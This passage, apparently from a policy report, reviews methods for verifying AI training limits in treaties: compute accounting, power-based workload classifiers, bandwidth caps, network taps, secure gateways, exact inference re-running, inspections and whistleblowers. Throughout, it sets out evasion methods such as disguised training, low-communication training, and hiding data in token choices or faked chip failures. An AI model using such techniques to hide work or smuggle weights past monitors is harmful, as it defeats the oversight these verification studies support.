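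The verifier first has to know what signature to expect. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier run the declared workload on similar chips in a trusted cluster, or that the operator derive the signature from a model of the workload. They also warn that an operator might fit the work into fewer chip-hours without altering its signature, which would free up chip-hours that still looked accounted for.

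Early studies of such signatures are encouraging but limited. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected training from a facility's power readings, but only in simulation. The detector in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Baker and colleagues see signatures partly as a complement to the first version, because an unexpected signature might reveal an operator that had found a way to exceed the assumed utilisation.

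A verifier doesn't need to estimate efficiency for chips that are physically unable to join a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow connections to everything else. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's questions and answers but not the constant exchange of updates that training across many pods usually requires. A single pod of 128 H100s running at 50 percent utilisation would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the verifier could subtract the pod's chip-hours from the total without checking what it computed in a given month.

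This limit works only for sites, or parts of sites, that don't need fast connections for permitted work. It would be no use for the approved run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and might be too restrictive for models that handle images or video. Better methods of training over slow connections could also make it ineffective.

### A simpler audit for cloud companies

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) say in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that cloud companies could do a more basic form of accounting within about a year. Their "compute provisioning audits" would enforce a cap on how much computation a provider may sell to certain customers. The provider would calculate each customer's FLOP with the formula used for a site's ceiling. If it couldn't measure utilisation, it would use a default figure or infer one from power draw. It would then check that the jobs add up to the chip-hours it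 had billed, and report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to approved auditors.

The default utilisation matters as much here as in Baker and colleagues' formula. Assuming 40 percent utilisation, a customer billed for 500,000 H100-hours would have used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 60 percent, the figure would be 1.1 × 10^24, so the default could decide whether the customer is judged to have broken a cap of 10^24. Customers could also spread their work among several providers, which is why Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

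These audits measure how much computation a customer received but don't verify what the customer did with it. They also rely on the provider's own records. They are therefore suitable for a government supervising companies that have something to lose, such as access to American chips. A foreign state would have little reason to trust them if the provider and its government were working together.

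### Why the same margin of error becomes more serious

If a verifier can reliably explain 90 percent of the chip-hours at the example site, the other 10 percent could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a month at 50 percent utilisation. The verifier might judge that tolerable today, but each year an operator will be able to do more with the same 10 percent, for two reasons.

Sites are growing. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is an imperfect guide to the capacity of individual sites, because the growth can also come from longer runs and from using several sites at once. But if a site's capacity grew at that rate, an unexplained tenth of its chip-hours would perform 25 times as many operations two years from now as it does today.

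The second is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates the improvement at about threefold a year, so that 1,000 H100s in 2024 could do what took about 10,000 in 2022. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from models' test scores, also found that capabilities would continue to rise even if developers stopped increasing training computation.

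The table combines the two rates and expresses the unexplained tenth as the number of FLOP needed to train an equally capable model with today's algorithms.

| Years from now | Site that stays the same size | Site that grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^26 |

After two years, an operator could use the unexplained tenth of the growing site to train a model as capable as one that takes 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. That is nearly twice the 3 × 10^26 FLOP calculated earlier for a run on 100,000 H100s. Even if the operator added no chips, the unexplained part would become about nine times as useful over those two years.

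The rate of algorithmic progress is the less certain of the two. One 2024 estimate implies that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain depends heavily on the size of the run, and that for runs of around 10^16 FLOP it could be as little as 20-fold in a decade, or 35 percent a year. At larger scales, most of the improvement came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The higher estimate is therefore more relevant to the large runs that treaties address, but progress that comes mainly from a few big changes may not arrive at a steady threefold a year. At the lower rate, the growing site's unexplained tenth would still be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP after two years.

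How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rule. If governments want to know about models close to the current frontier, the threshold can rise as the largest runs grow, and a 10 percent error stays about as serious. If they want to prevent anyone from building a model with a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help design a biological weapon, the amount of computation they have to detect shrinks each year while the amount they can't explain grows.

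Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could keep AI below a fixed level of ability indefinitely, but they think it could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before those models spread. They therefore think outside sensors are best suited to the early years of an agreement, or to a longer period if society becomes better able to withstand misuse of AI. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production and purchases, and perhaps large experiments with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues call this costly.

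The verifier can also try to reduce the margin itself. A sensor on every AI chip would give more precise readings than one on each rack of servers, but it would require millions of devices worldwide. More precise readings would not correct a wrong assumption about utilisation or recomputation, so the verifier would also need better models of how efficiently each new generation of chips and software can run. To keep the unexplained capacity of the growing site at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would have to explain 98 percent of the chip-hours after one year and 99.6 percent after two, even without allowing for better algorithms.

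## Telling training from other work by power draw and network traffic

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a chip is running from readings such as its power draw, without access to its code or data. A verifier that can explain only 90 percent of a site's chip-hours would worry less about the other 10 percent if it knew they were spent on inference. Classification takes less preparation than matching each declared job to its own physical signature, because the verifier only has to recognise training in general.

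### What training looks like on a meter

In each step of a training run, all the chips compute at once and then pause to combine their updates. The whole cluster's power use therefore rises and falls regularly, about once a second in the published measurements that Kimpson and colleagues draw on. Inference lacks this regular pattern because it has no updates to combine and users send requests at irregular times.

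Training and inference also differ in how they draw power across a whole site. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, but when many of them go idle together, the site's draw can fall to 20 or 25 percent within seconds and recover just as fast. During inference, power draw rises and falls randomly.

Researchers were sorting computing jobs by such patterns before anybody proposed using them in a treaty. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud companies help enforce AI rules, mentions a classifier that used technical records from more than 3,000 jobs to distinguish ten different designs of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Copos and Peisert in 2020, and Köhler and colleagues in 2021, classified jobs on high-performance computers with similar accuracy using power draw alone. Nobody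 in these studies was trying to disguise one job as another, so the results are a fair guide to sorting honest customers' work but a poor guide to catching an operator that wants to mislead the verifier.

### Three tests against disguised training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier against deliberate attempts to disguise training. The classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

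The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. To simulate an operator using a new kind of disguise, they trained the classifier on all but one family of disguises and tested it on the omitted family. It detected training spread over several chips at least 99.6 percent of the time, which is encouraging because a large run needs many chips. It did worst against an evader that had studied the previous version of the classifier, detecting between 43 and 87 percent of cases. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed a little fine-tuning into a lot of ordinary inference.

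The classifier also mislabeled other work as training about 3 percent of the time. If all 10,000 chips in the example cluster were serving a chatbot, the classifier would flag about 300 of them at any moment. A verifier would have to ignore single alarms and look for chips that were flagged repeatedly.

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. An operator that controls the software on its servers could replay old readings from a legitimate job, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs secure hardware on the chip to sign the readings. Those signatures raise the same doubts about keys and chipmakers as any log a chip keeps about itself.

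An outside sensor avoids this problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer relative of the H100, and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other jobs, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power draw when the chip updated the weights. Accuracy hardly changed with only one reading in 256, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

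They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A classifier trained without examples of the disguise it was tested on caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, thinly spread fine-tuning, only 48 to 88 percent of the time until the researchers added a rule that checks specifically for the dip, which raised detection to at least 98 percent. They wrote that rule after seeing the disguise, so the improvement is little evidence of how well they would detect an operator that had also found a way to hide the dip.

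A probe on every chip would mean millions of sensors, so Kimpson and colleagues asked what a single power meter for a whole facility could detect. Their method comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where researchers look for a faint tone whose pitch drifts. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second slices, measures the strength of each frequency in each slice, and finds the slowly changing path through the slices that stands out most. Training, unlike inference, leaves such a path because its steps are regular, even if heat or a faulty chip changes their pace.

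In simulations, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the pace was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent.

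Of the eight disguises Kimpson and colleagues tried, only one hid more than a quarter of the five-minute recordings. It made the training steps extremely irregular, and its strongest form hid 73 percent of the recordings. But by combining a day's 288 recordings, the verifier caught 87 percent of the disguised runs, with about one false alarm per thousand days of honest work. In a test on a very small model, the irregular steps also meant the operator needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. If the same held at large scale, an operator hiding a run of 10^24 FLOP would have to conceal nearly 2 × 10^24 FLOP from compute accounting.

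| Study | Source of the readings | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own sensors, on machines with up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | A probe on the power cables of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | A simulated facility meter | At least 96% detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |

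The largest real machine in the three studies had eight chips, so the evidence about a cluster of thousands is all simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to devise their own model of inference and couldn't check it against a real site. They also list other sources of a regular rhythm, such as servers that process documents in large batches and the circuits that manage a chip's power. An operator could also install a large battery that charges and discharges with each training step, so that the meter records a flat load. The verifier could then move the meter between the battery and the chips.

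A more important limit for a treaty is that a training detector can't measure how large a run is. The draft treaty of 2025 leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, so a site might lawfully train small models all year. Even reliable detection of training there would give the verifier no new information.

### Recording a baseline of permitted work

One remedy is to compare each site's readings with its own baseline. An inspector briefly examines the code running on a cluster to confirm that it does only permitted work, while sensors record the baseline. After the inspector leaves, the verifier watches for departures from it. The operator has to show its code once, under supervision, and the verifier does not need a general picture of what inference looks like. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting their detector's alarm threshold in a similar way, using readings from the same facility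 during a period known to be free of training. A baseline could also include permitted small training runs, so that only a larger or different pattern would raise an alarm.

The baseline goes out of date whenever the operator changes its models or software. If a company updates its chatbot every week, the verifier would have to either arrange a weekly visit or investigate an alarm each week. The operator can also distort the baseline by scheduling permitted work that resembles training, such as processing documents in large batches, while the inspector is there. Later training would then be hard to distinguish from the baseline. Inspectors could reduce this risk by arriving unannounced and recording at several times of day.

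### Reinforcement learning as mostly inference

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, which classification assumes are different activities. The model's attempts at a task, which developers call rollouts, are ordinary inference. The chips update the weights only after a program or another model has scored the attempts.

Rollouts can take up most of the chip time. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about 6, but chips usually run at much lower utilisation when generating text than when training. If utilisation is 10 percent for generation and 40 percent for training, each token takes 20 units of chip time to generate and 15 to train on, so inference accounts for 57 percent of the chip-hours. If the developer trains on only a quarter of the rollouts, that share rises to 84 percent.

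The developer can also make the rollouts on one group of chips and update the weights on another. A sensor on the first group would correctly show inference. The work is part of a training run because of where the text goes afterwards, which a power meter can't show. A treaty therefore has to state whether rollouts count towards the size of a run. If they do, classifying work as training or inference can't measure the run, because a chatbot would produce much the same readings. Ansari warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge.

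The verifier can also check network traffic. In reinforcement learning, the chips that make rollouts have to keep receiving new weights, while a chatbot can run on the same weights for months.

### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A verifier can make training impractical on chips that are supposed to do only inference, instead of trying to recognise it. O'Gara and colleagues call fast communication between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced systems, and therefore an important point for verification and enforcement. Dividing the chips into pods and capping the traffic between pods limits this communication.

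How well the cap works depends on how much data each job has to move. A model with a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, has 2 terabytes (TB) of updates to share. A link of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes (MB) a second, so the exchange takes

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 1.25 × 10^8 bytes per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

In ordinary training, the groups would have to do this at every step. A group of about 50 chips generating text, at the 2,000 tokens per chip per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume, produces 100,000 tokens a second. At about 4 bytes each, the group sends only 0.4 MB a second, or a third of a percent of what the link can carry.

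*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. The engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that caps the traffic of each tray of servers, using network cards with their own processors. The verifier needs to know only how much data moved, not what it contained, so the operator reveals few secrets.

The main weakness is that training doesn't require communication at every step. In the DiLoCo family of methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their results only occasionally. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on treaty verification, says one version cuts traffic between data centres by orders of magnitude and trains the model equally well. The table shows how much a cap would slow down a run in which each step takes 10 seconds of computation and the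 full update is 2 TB.

| How the groups communicate | Slowdown at 1 gigabit per second | Slowdown at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full update at every step | 1,600 times | 160,000 times |
| Full update every 500 steps | 4.2 times | 320 times |
| Update compressed to a sixteenth, every 500 steps | 1.2 times | 21 times |

A cap that looks prohibitive for ordinary training would barely delay an operator using the method in the table that sends the least data. These figures also assume that the chips stop computing while they exchange data, which newer versions of DiLoCo avoid. But they assume that the model learns just as well with rare, compressed updates, which becomes less likely as the number of groups grows. A frontier run might need thousands of groups.

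Tightening the cap to 10 megabits per second would help, but it would also restrict permitted work. Cankaya and colleagues note that companies usually send each token of a chatbot's answer in its own package, which adds about 200 bytes. At 100,000 tokens a second, the packaging alone would take up 20 megabytes a second, 16 times what the tighter link could carry. The operator could add the packaging outside the capped link, but not every service's traffic could be reduced this way. A high-definition video stream takes about 5 megabits per second, so a group of chips producing video for 1,000 people would need 500 times the tighter cap.

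A bandwidth cap would slow reinforcement learning by delaying the delivery of new weights to the chips that generate rollouts. At 1 gigabit per second, sending a full set of weights would take at least 4.4 hours. An operator that trained only a small add-on to the model could send the add-on in minutes.

### Network taps and secure add-on processors

Baker and colleagues list network taps as one of their layers of verification. A tap records the data being moved instead of capping the amount. It computes hashes of the traffic, and the operator keeps the full record. The verifier can later ask for samples and re-run the computation that supposedly produced them.

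Taps could go on the connections between chips or on the cables that link the data centre to the outside world. Inside the cluster, they would record the numbers that chips exchange during training, which is direct evidence of what the chips are computing, but the traffic there is enormous. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unsolved engineering problems, including whether a fibre's signal stays strong enough when a tap takes part of the light, and whether factories could make enough taps in time. Taps on the outside cables handle much less data. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Amodo and another developer, Ulyssean, have built prototype taps.

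FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is the proposal to put a guarantee processor beside each AI chip to issue receipts for the data the chip processes. Its technical volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes a design based on an interlock, a device that the chip's data has to pass through. The volume also considers adapting the chip's existing network card and adding the hardware to chips already in use. One of its examples is counting the FLOP of a job that runs on many chips.

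The hardware would normally summarise the receipts without showing the verifier the details. For questions too complicated to answer this way, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a representative of the verifier could examine the data in a controlled room and leave with only a conclusion. In the future, that representative might be an AI agent, which would make it easier to guarantee that no other information left the room.

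An unsolved problem is that an operator could bring in the results of computation done elsewhere, disguised as training data. The receipts would then show a smaller run than the one that actually produced the model. Ansari describes the whole FlexHEG framework as at an early design stage. It also depends on a secure processor that both sides trust, which two rival governments may never have.

### A gateway that records everything

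Several designs from 2026 try to work without any processor that both sides must trust. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes isolating the operator's machines so that all their traffic passes through a device that records hashes of it. The verifier then picks outputs at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted them. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for a hidden message. The operator could rerun the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could rerun it inside one that the operator controls, or the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof.

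Cankaya and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a recorder, which they call a Secure Gateway Device. They designed it for data centres that answer customers' questions.

1. Guards and inspectors make sure that no data can leave the building except through the gateway.
2. An answer on its way to a customer reaches the gateway, which overwrites the parts of the data's addressing information that could hide a message. Where it needs random numbers for this, both sides contribute one in secret, reveal them together and combine them, so neither side controls the result.
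3. The gateway holds the data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise send signals through the timing.
4. A processor supplied by the verifier computes hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. On the way, a passive splitter (a piece of glass that divides a beam of light) gives the operator a copy, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
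5. The operator stores the full contents for as long as the agreement requires.
6. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator loads the matching questions and answers, along with the model, into a trusted cluster, which re-runs the model and compares the results.

The same procedure applies to incoming data, except that the gateway can't remove hidden messages from customers' questions, which could contain anything.

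The verifier needs to re-run only a small random sample of the work, and the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If a share *p* of the outputs is false, the chance that *n* random checks all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. As *If you can't trust then verify* points out, 300 checks without a failure therefore give 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the traffic is false, and 10,000 checks lower that limit to 0.03 percent.

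Inference suits this kind of check because each answer has a clear beginning and end. According to the essay, checking a training run the same way would normally require the operator to turn over the whole data centre and repeat the work since the last checkpoint.

### How much could still get out

The gateway limits how much unexplained information can leave a data centre. It doesn't directly stop anybody from training a forbidden model inside, but the operator couldn't openly serve customers with that model, because its answers wouldn't match the declared model's. To use the forbidden model elsewhere, the operator would have to smuggle the weights out.

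The best place to hide data in network traffic is the wording of the model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number determines which one it produces. If the verifier knows the seed for those random numbers, it can re-run the model and predict nearly every token. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to check that a company is running the model it claims to run. The check can detect a heavily compressed copy of the model within 300 tokens, so an operator would struggle to serve customers with such a copy and use the spare chips for something else.

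A few choices remain open because rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. An operator could use those choices to encode a message. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studied this as a way to steal a model. On a model with 30 billion weights, its check reduced the usable capacity to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum. At that rate, a 1 TB model that could have been sent out of a server in a day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another, a difference that would matter to a verifier making thousands of checks a day.

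A large data centre produces so many tokens that even this small leak is serious. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 bits per token. They estimate that 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the 10,000 chips in the example cluster would leak 2 megabits per second and take about 46 days. These are worst cases in which every chip is busy and the operator controls every answer, but a verifier couldn't rule them out.

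Exact re-running would close most of this gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the type of chip, the software versions and a few other settings stay the same. The operator also has to record one extra number per step, which is how many requests the chip was processing together. Only certain routines for compressed models gave truly random results. This approach doesn't slow the chips down, whereas Gensyn's reproducible training ran about five times slower than normal.

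The verifier might not need the same type of chip as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four Nvidia chips round numbers, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights.

Rounding can also expose hidden work, because processing an undeclared request alongside a declared one usually changes the last digits of the declared result. But when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number of requests stopped affecting the result, so an extra request at that stage would not change those digits.

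Even if exact re-running removed the open choices, an operator could still send some false answers and hope the verifier didn't check them. After 10,000 clean checks, up to 0.03 percent of the example cluster's tokens might still be false. At about 17 bits per token, the false tokens could carry 0.1 megabits per second, and sending out a 1 TB model at that rate would take two and a half years.

Even perfect re-running would not stop every leak. The operator could pretend that a chip had failed partway through an answer and use the stopping point as a signal. Given how often chips really fail, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly one sentence, out of a cluster of 200,000 chips. That is too little to leak a model's weights but enough to leak the result of an experiment, such as which of two training methods worked better. The operator could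 then use the better method at an unmonitored site. Cankaya and colleagues accept this risk and recommend taps inside the cluster or compute accounting to catch the hidden work itself.

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration model. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed. The estimates also assume that data can leave only through the gateway, which depends on physical security. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that combines taps with re-running, with a target cost below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1 percent.

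Reinforcement learning remains the hardest case. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that developers might have to send some rollouts through the taps even though the text doesn't match what the declared model would have produced. It concludes that they could probably get around this because the existing prototypes allow so much slack. It therefore proposes requiring chips to prove that declared work occupies more than 95 percent of their computation, leaving less than 5 percent for secret rollouts. The verifier would also wipe the inference servers' memory every few minutes, before a new set of weights could finish loading. At 1 gigabit per second, a full 2 TB set would take 4.4 hours to load, though a small add-on might arrive between wipes. The essay estimates that such measures could probably delay AI development by at least a year if governments introduced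 them early enough.

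## On-site inspection and the legal duty to keep training records

Many of the devices described so far exist only as designs or prototypes, but developers already keep written records of training for their own use. European Union law requires some of these records.

### Training records in European and American law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the model's design, the sources of its training data, the computation and time used for training, and the energy consumption. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can demand this documentation, but the public can't. Developers of openly released models are exempt unless the model counts as a systemic risk, which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer must notify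 the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or supplying false information.

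Commission guidelines from July 2025 let developers report an estimate of the computation that can be off by up to 30 percent. They can base it either on the number, speed, utilisation and running time of the chips, or on the size of the model and the amount of data. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, a 30 percent error is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the upper limit in the 2025 draft treaty. The act also doesn't apply to AI built solely for military purposes, which a treaty verifier would particularly want to know about.

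The United States briefly had a different reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, and about how they protected the resulting weights. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. With both sets of figures, a regulator could at least have asked whether a company's reported runs accounted for the use of its chips. The department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not adopted it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

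State laws have not replaced this duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks. The act doesn't require them to report how much computation a training run took or which chips they used. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

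Cloud companies hold another set of records because they bill by the chip-hour. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers also keep records of customers' usage that regulators could consult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers know-your-customer rules unlikely to work for treaties, since an adversary could split one large job to look like several.

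None of these laws sets up a routine check of the records against the hardware. The AI Office can question a developer's arithmetic and examine its model, but the act doesn't provide for counting the chips or reading the power meters behind a reported figure. A cloud company's bills are its own account of what it sold. The records these laws require are therefore self-reported, and the main reason to believe them is that a developer risks a fine for lying.

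A treaty would require much fuller records than the AI Act does, including complete training transcripts and perhaps the questions that customers put to a model. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a large model. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because the data may include medical records or classified intelligence, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any of their data. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could delete usage data after a few days if no discrepancy appears, let large customers store their own, or keep only a small sample that the verifier picks from a list of hashes.

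### What inspectors would examine

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe separate inspections of data centres and of AI developers. At a data centre, inspectors would

- compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, and look for signs of tampering;
- check that the chips are approved models and that their combined speed is within any agreed cap;
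- read the chips' activity logs to see whether the operator used them as declared and ran only licensed code;
- examine the transcripts of large training runs.

Inspectors would visit a developer's offices to review code, check that the company carries out the tests and safeguards it promised, and interview key staff.

Wasil and colleagues note that a data-centre inspection could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips keep some kind of activity log. No chip in commercial use keeps the weight snapshots that Shavit proposed. Inspectors who visited the example cluster today would have to rely on the operator's software records, which the operator could alter.

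Inspectors could compare the training records with other records that the operator would also have to falsify. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing an organisation's finances and asking whether its declared activities make sense. For example, they would be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. A month of weather simulation on the example cluster would take 7.2 million chip-hours, worth about $14 million at $2 each. Inspectors could ask who paid for it and what became of the forecasts.

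How often inspectors visit matters more for computing than for weapons. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. That is reasonable for missiles, which take a long time to build or move. But 18 evenly spaced visits would be 20 days apart, and the example cluster could exceed the draft treaty's limit in three days. Inspectors would need either trustworthy records of the days between visits or a permanent presence, which the earlier START I treaty allowed at certain sites.

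Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention spend more time at plants that handle more dangerous chemicals, and a treaty on AI could similarly concentrate inspections on the largest clusters. It could also copy the Convention's challenge inspections, which a state that suspects a breach can request at short notice, leaving the operator little time to prepare false records.

### The reading room

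To protect the operator's secrets, an agreement has to specify where inspectors work, who watches them and what they can take away.

For power meters and other sensors, Baker and colleagues follow the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors read the devices on site under the owner's supervision, so the devices don't have to transmit anything. The owner can check a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions.

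Code and internal plans are harder to protect, because anyone who reads them learns the secrets they contain. Baker and colleagues propose that an employee of the operator, who already knows those secrets, read them instead.

1. The operator loads its declarations onto a personal computer. They might include the training code and a breakdown of how much computing each project received. The model's weights stay elsewhere because they would normally need a whole cluster.
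2. Both sides secure the room. An employee who worked on a declared project sits down at the computer and reads the parts about that work.
3. A representative of each side supervises from a position where neither can see the screen or the keyboard. The verifier therefore doesn't learn the code, and the operator can't tell which passages made the employee hesitate.
4. The employee tells the verifier whether the declarations match what happened.
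5. The verifier takes away only a hash, which it can use to confirm that the operator made the same declarations elsewhere, for instance to the trusted cluster that re-runs parts of its training.

This needs no new technology. It works, however, only if at least some employees are willing to contradict their employer.

If doubts remain, the verifier's own inspectors could read the code. Baker and colleagues treat this as a late step in an investigation. The operator and verifier would first show the declarations to more of the operator's staff, and could let the automated tests report more than pass or fail.

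*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more willing to use inspectors from the start. It suggests that they could live on site and have limited contact with their home country, so they couldn't easily pass on what they read. It also recommends building AI data centres away from military bases and ordinary data centres, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets. But it acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips run. An operator could show them the source code of a chatbot while its chips ran something else. Inspectors therefore also need evidence from the chips, such as a weight snapshot or a power reading taken during the visit.

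The inspectors' nationality also affects how much an operator will show them. An operator may trust a neutral body more than a rival government, but a neutral body would take longer to set up and wouldn't have a major power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

### Employees as a check on the records

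Falsifying a training record takes at least one person, and others may notice. An engineer may know that the declared model isn't the one the team trained, or cluster staff may remember a large job that is missing from the log. They could report this as whistleblowers, and interviews can also reveal it unintentionally when two people's accounts don't match.

Baker and colleagues counted the people that developers publicly credited for three well-known models. The table's last two columns show the chance that at least one core contributor would report a violation, if each decided independently and had the same small chance of reporting it.

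| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of a report at 1% each | Chance of a report at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 57% | 8% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 89% | 20% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 99.9% | 51% |

The companies define contributors differently, and the true number of potential witnesses is larger than their lists show. The GPT-4 figures leave out Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure, and the lists probably also omit people such as data-centre maintenance workers. But these were commercial projects whose staff had no reason to hide that they were training a model. A state planning a forbidden run would choose a smaller, more loyal team and tell each member as little as possible. The members would also share loyalties and fears, so they wouldn't decide independently whether to speak up. Baker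 and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes and interviews would be.

A verifier can try to make reporting safer for whistleblowers. Encrypted messages don't protect an employee whose computer is compromised or whose screen is in view of a camera, so Baker and colleagues propose that the operator regularly send staff to a nearby building that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a long conversation wouldn't give a whistleblower away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that interviews should take place in neutral locations and that governments could guarantee whistleblowers asylum.

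The operator could leave people who might reveal cheating off the list of staff, or send impostors to interviews. To guard against this, the verifier could compare the list with research publications and social media, and ask questions that only somebody in the declared job could answer. It couldn't interview everyone at the largest suppliers, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have around 100,000 employees. But some kinds of cheating require rare skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has between 100 and 200 hardware security researchers, including students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. A verifier could give most of the leading researchers a chance to report any request to defeat a monitoring device.

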